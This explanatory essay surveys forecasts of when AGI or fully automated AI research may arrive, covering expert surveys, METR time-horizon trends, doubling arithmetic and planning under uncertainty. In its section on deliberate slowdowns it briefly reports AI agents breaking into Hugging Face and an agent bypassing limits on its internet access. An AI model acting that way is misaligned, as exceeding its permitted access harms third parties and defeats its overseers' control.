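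Predictions of the date do differ widely, and a lack of feedback is a good explanation. As Armstrong and Sotala note, experts judge best when they see many similar cases and soon learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, but someone who predicts when the first human-level AI will arrive can check only once, perhaps decades later. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than experts' unaided judgement.

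### Different events under similar names

Surveys avoid relying on people who volunteer predictions, but their results depend heavily on the question asked. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the typical expert gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050.

The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The forecast for when machines could fully automate every occupation was much later, with an even chance by 2116.

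The date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the dates were then 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, still 56 years apart. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as surgeon or priest, and of everything that could keep a machine out of them.

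A survey of 103 researchers in October 2026 shows how vague the term "AGI" is. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said that AGI already existed, while 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. All of them had the same definition, a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. They presumably had access to the same chatbots too, so much of the disagreement must be about what counts as matching a person.

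Even careful forecasters can misreport what a question measured. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on many kinds of questions) what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert answered 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism. Someone who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would also be certain that most of the panel wouldn't, so the expected share of the panel is different from the probability of rapid progress.

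The predicted date also depends on whether it refers to when AI can do a job or when it actually does it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives an even chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge work by 2034. He gives another even chance that, within ten years of reaching that point, AI would be doing half of that work in practice. His forecast for "when AI takes over office work" could therefore be 2034 or the 2040s, depending on which event is meant.

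### Small differences in a steep trend

Many recent forecasts start from METR's time horizons. METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve to each system's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *s* is how sharply the AI system's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the system's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would take, not by how long the AI system works.

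A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The same curve would put it at about seven minutes at 90%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a test requiring only 50% success does not measure reliability. Unreliability matters much more for research when failures go unnoticed for months than when a quick check can catch them.

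Researchers can extrapolate the horizon's exponential growth to predict a date, but the date depends on which trend they use. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes one researcher at a leading AI company who said that if the trend is real, "then you can put it on a calendar".

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, and

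log₂(13.9) ≈ 3.8 doublings

In January 2026 METR calculated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates are mostly close to four months. At 89 days each, 3.8 doublings take about 11 months, which gives a date of January 2027. At four months each they take 15 months, which gives May 2027, and at 196 days each they take 24 months, which gives early 2028.

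The starting point is uncertain too. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. These are the resulting times, in months from February 2026, until a model has a horizon of one working month:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At four months each | At 196 days each |
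|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | 15 | 20 | 33 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 11 | 15 | 24 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The answers range from four months to almost three years, although every cell in the table assumes steady exponential growth.

Nobody knows how long a time horizon a system would need to automate AI research. If a month isn't enough and the system has to handle projects that take a person a year, the horizon must double another 3.6 times, which would take 14 months at four months per doubling. A ten-year research programme would require 6.9 doublings beyond the month, or more than two years.

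### Tests that run out of hard tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Lee explains that the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval was so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. In May 2026 METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. AI progress might therefore speed up or slow down for months without the test detecting it.

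*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new results that METR published in November 2026. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

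These results matter for the date because choosing what to study is part of research. If judgement improves as fast as programming but started from a lower level, it will reach the level research needs, but later. If it improves more slowly, we can't use the programming trend to predict when research will no longer need people.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin says he thinks the original tasks were too artificial to support any such forecast. A program could score all of them, none involved working with other agents, and very few penalized mistakes. He also criticizes METR for measuring how long people take on the tasks with a small, unrepresentative sample of its own peers.

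Some errors of this kind would have a limited effect on a forecast. If real tasks were always ten times harder than METR's, every horizon would be ten times too long, but the trend would keep its slope. The forecast date would move later by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. The error would be much larger if the difference between test tasks and real ones kept growing.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between AI's test results and its performance on real work is growing. He used data on real research work inside AI companies to estimate how long a task AI can complete with 80% success, and got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating from METR's tests gave times 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. A 33-fold difference is only five doublings, or 20 months if the figure doubles every four months, but Naam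 finds that OpenAI's figure rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied.

Naam's figures have problems too. They include an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools and, like OpenAI's own success rates, they depend on which tasks researchers delegate. Part of the difference from METR's results also comes from the people used for comparison, because METR times skilled programmers who may be new to a problem, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Even so, Naam's data come from the work that an intelligence explosion would have to automate, so they are a serious reason not to read dates straight off METR's graph.

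### A trend that may change as it continues

All the dates in the table are based on a fixed doubling time. The feedback loop could shorten it, and a shortage of computing power or good ideas could lengthen it.

Suppose a model's horizon is 12 hours and the next doubling takes four months. Eight doublings would bring it to about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of work. If every doubling takes four months, all eight take 32 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 23 months, and if each takes 10% more, they take 46. But the first three doublings take about 11 months in the faster case, 12 in the steady case and 13 in the slower one. A forecaster would have to tell these cases apart by a difference of about a month, using horizon measurements that can be wrong by a factor of five.

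In November METR gave the strongest evidence so far that the pace of AI progress has already changed, after its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Four years of progress at the old pace would take about three years at the lower rate and 16 months at the higher.

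METR's finding goes further than Anthropic's statement in September that it had seen no sustained doubling of its research speed. But outsiders can't check the finding properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes two other reservations. The index METR relied on measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

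### Deliberate slowdowns

People can also change the date on purpose. In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run until the end of that month. In September an agent bypassed limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to control its pace. Later that month President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

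A forecaster would have had to predict the accident, the company's response and the politics, none of which follows from a trend in computing power or test scores.

It is also hard to predict how much a pause would delay progress. Pausing one kind of training for two weeks may delay progress by less than two weeks, because researchers can keep developing methods. If every company stopped all work for a year, they would miss three doublings at the four-month pace. If they kept improving their algorithms and buying chips, they could make up part of the delay quickly once training resumed.

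A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a prediction of superintelligence in 2027 persuaded governments to stop the largest training runs, the prediction would fail, even if it had been right about what would otherwise have happened. A date is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster states what they assume companies and governments will do. Mowshowitz does this in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks AI could fully automate AI research in 2027, but that the date would be later if companies or governments agreed to limit the pace.

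### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much one group's dates can change. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had an intelligence explosion pass human level in mid-2027. By December 2025, its model forecast AI that could develop software almost on its own for May 2031 and superintelligence for July 2034, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the group reviewed its scenario in February 2026, found that progress had run at about two-thirds of the expected pace, and forecast AGI for 2029 to 2032.

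After METR's November report, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half and says he disagrees with the group about this, so the group evidently puts it above half. The milestones aren't identical, but within about a year and a half the group's expected dates moved about four years later and then most of the way back.

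The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the institute's survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, an even chance that this would happen by 2050. People often quote 2050 without the condition. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so their even-chance date would be later than 2050. The standard was also demanding, because AI had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

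In July 2026, the median forecast for "weakly general" AI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, was August 2028. The median for a fuller version was October 2032. That version includes assembling a model car, which requires a robot as well as a capable program.

| Forecasters | Made in | Event | Middle date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Dec. 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
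| AI researchers | Dec. 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Apr.–May 2026 | AGI, by a demanding standard | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Its superforecasters | Apr.–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | Nov. 2026 | AI research fully automated | Apparently 2027 |

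Averaging these dates would make no sense, because an AI system could automate AI research, which happens mostly on computers, years before machines could do every occupation. The older forecasts also came before important evidence. AI researchers answered the survey in December 2024, before AI wrote much of the code at AI companies, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered before the mathematical results of the autumn.

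People disagree about the date even when they mean the same event and have the same evidence. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 to find out why. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Fifteen researchers distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas for it, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

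The interviews suggest several explanations for the split. Staff at the companies had watched people's confident objections fail year after year. Their managers also encouraged talk of self-improving AI, and some staff acknowledged that believers are more likely to take such jobs. Sceptics pointed out that the companies need to impress investors. In universities, colleagues reward criticism, and one doctoral student said raising the subject could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Only 25 of the 182 researchers Field and colleagues invited took part, and many came through personal contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many hold each view.

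A larger survey found the same kind of division. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff, but only 39% of American adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Part of that difference is reasonable, since programming is easier to automate than nursing and the staff see models before the public does. But relying on insiders because they know more also means relying on the people most likely to have joined because they already believed in the technology.

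### The case for extrapolating

Some forecasters think these difficulties show only that a date needs a margin of error, and METR's data partly support them. By Lee's figures, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024. Doubling every seven months, the long-run average, would have brought the horizon to 2 hours and 40 minutes by February 2026. Doubling every 3.5 months, which *METR Time Horizons* identifies as the more recent trend, would have brought it to nearly 11 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The faster trend gave a close estimate, and even the slower one correctly implied that models would soon handle tasks lasting hours, but it was hard to know in advance which trend to use.

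*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found similar regularity outside programming. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 assessments of how well AI did text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Abilities mostly rose gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps. If the trend continues, the paper projects success rates of 88% to 97% on most such tasks by 2030. This forecast is useful to employers, but it concerns work of minimally sufficient quality, and frontier research requires much better work.

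Detailed forecasts have sometimes done well too. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, described year by year what he expected from AI up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander judges that Kokotajlo got most of it right, though Alexander isn't neutral, since he helped write *AI 2027*. American restrictions on chip exports and AI that could win at the board game Diplomacy came earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and the flood of AI propaganda he predicted didn't appear. One good forecast also stands out more when many others are forgotten. Still, the forecast was far better than a guess, and Kokotajlo made it before ChatGPT was released.

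Forecasters can also underestimate AI by being cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 81%. OpenAI presented its proof for one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, the year after the survey.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind" from insight, which helps explain when extrapolation works. People are fairly good at predicting grind, which is progress from a lot of hard work and money, because the efforts of many engineers average out, but they are bad at predicting insight. Nobody could have worked out from a graph when someone would settle the unit distance conjecture. The trends should give a roughly correct date for automating AI research if it needs only larger training runs, better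 data and many small improvements, but they may not if it needs a new idea. Of the researchers surveyed in October 2026, about half expected to need a breakthrough and a fifth were convinced that present methods are enough.

Extrapolation is also more reliable over short periods. A trend that has lasted six years is decent evidence about the next year, but the case for an intelligence explosion is that AI would change the process that produced the trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which forecasters judged how likely it was that six years of AI progress would soon fit into two. The typical expert in AI forecasting gave this a 20% chance and the typical superforecaster 8%. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI had come to outperform human researchers on month-long projects, so even seeing AI reach that point would have left forecasters unsure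 what came next.

### Planning with a wide range of dates

An event with a wide range of possible dates may still happen soon. Scott Alexander gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge work a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Given those odds, it would be reckless to plan as if nothing could happen before 2030, and just as mistaken to spend all one's savings as if 2027 were certain to be the end. His middle date alone is a poor guide to planning, because someone who was sure that AI would reach this level between 2033 and 2035 would have the same middle date but much less reason to prepare for 2027.

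A near date is still possible even though old predictions failed. Simon had no measurements of machines doing research, while today's forecasters have several, however imperfect. His mistake is a good reason for everyone to be less certain, including people who are sure that nothing will happen soon.

In AI Impacts' surveys, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Anyone who confidently expects the next survey to give an earlier date again should move their own date earlier now. Mowshowitz similarly criticizes people who changed their minds only after METR's report, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved both earlier and later, as one would expect from people responding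 to noisy evidence.

Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than there may be, or if it fails when AI takes longer than expected. Which precautions to start now depends on how long they take and how much they cost. Independent experts who can inspect AI companies take years to train, so a government that wants them has to start early, and they would be useful whether an intelligence explosion began in 2027 or 2040. Halting all large training runs is far more expensive, but a government could do it quickly if it had already prepared the laws and a way to check compliance. It could therefore wait for a warning sign before halting them, if the sign came early enough and companies had to report it.
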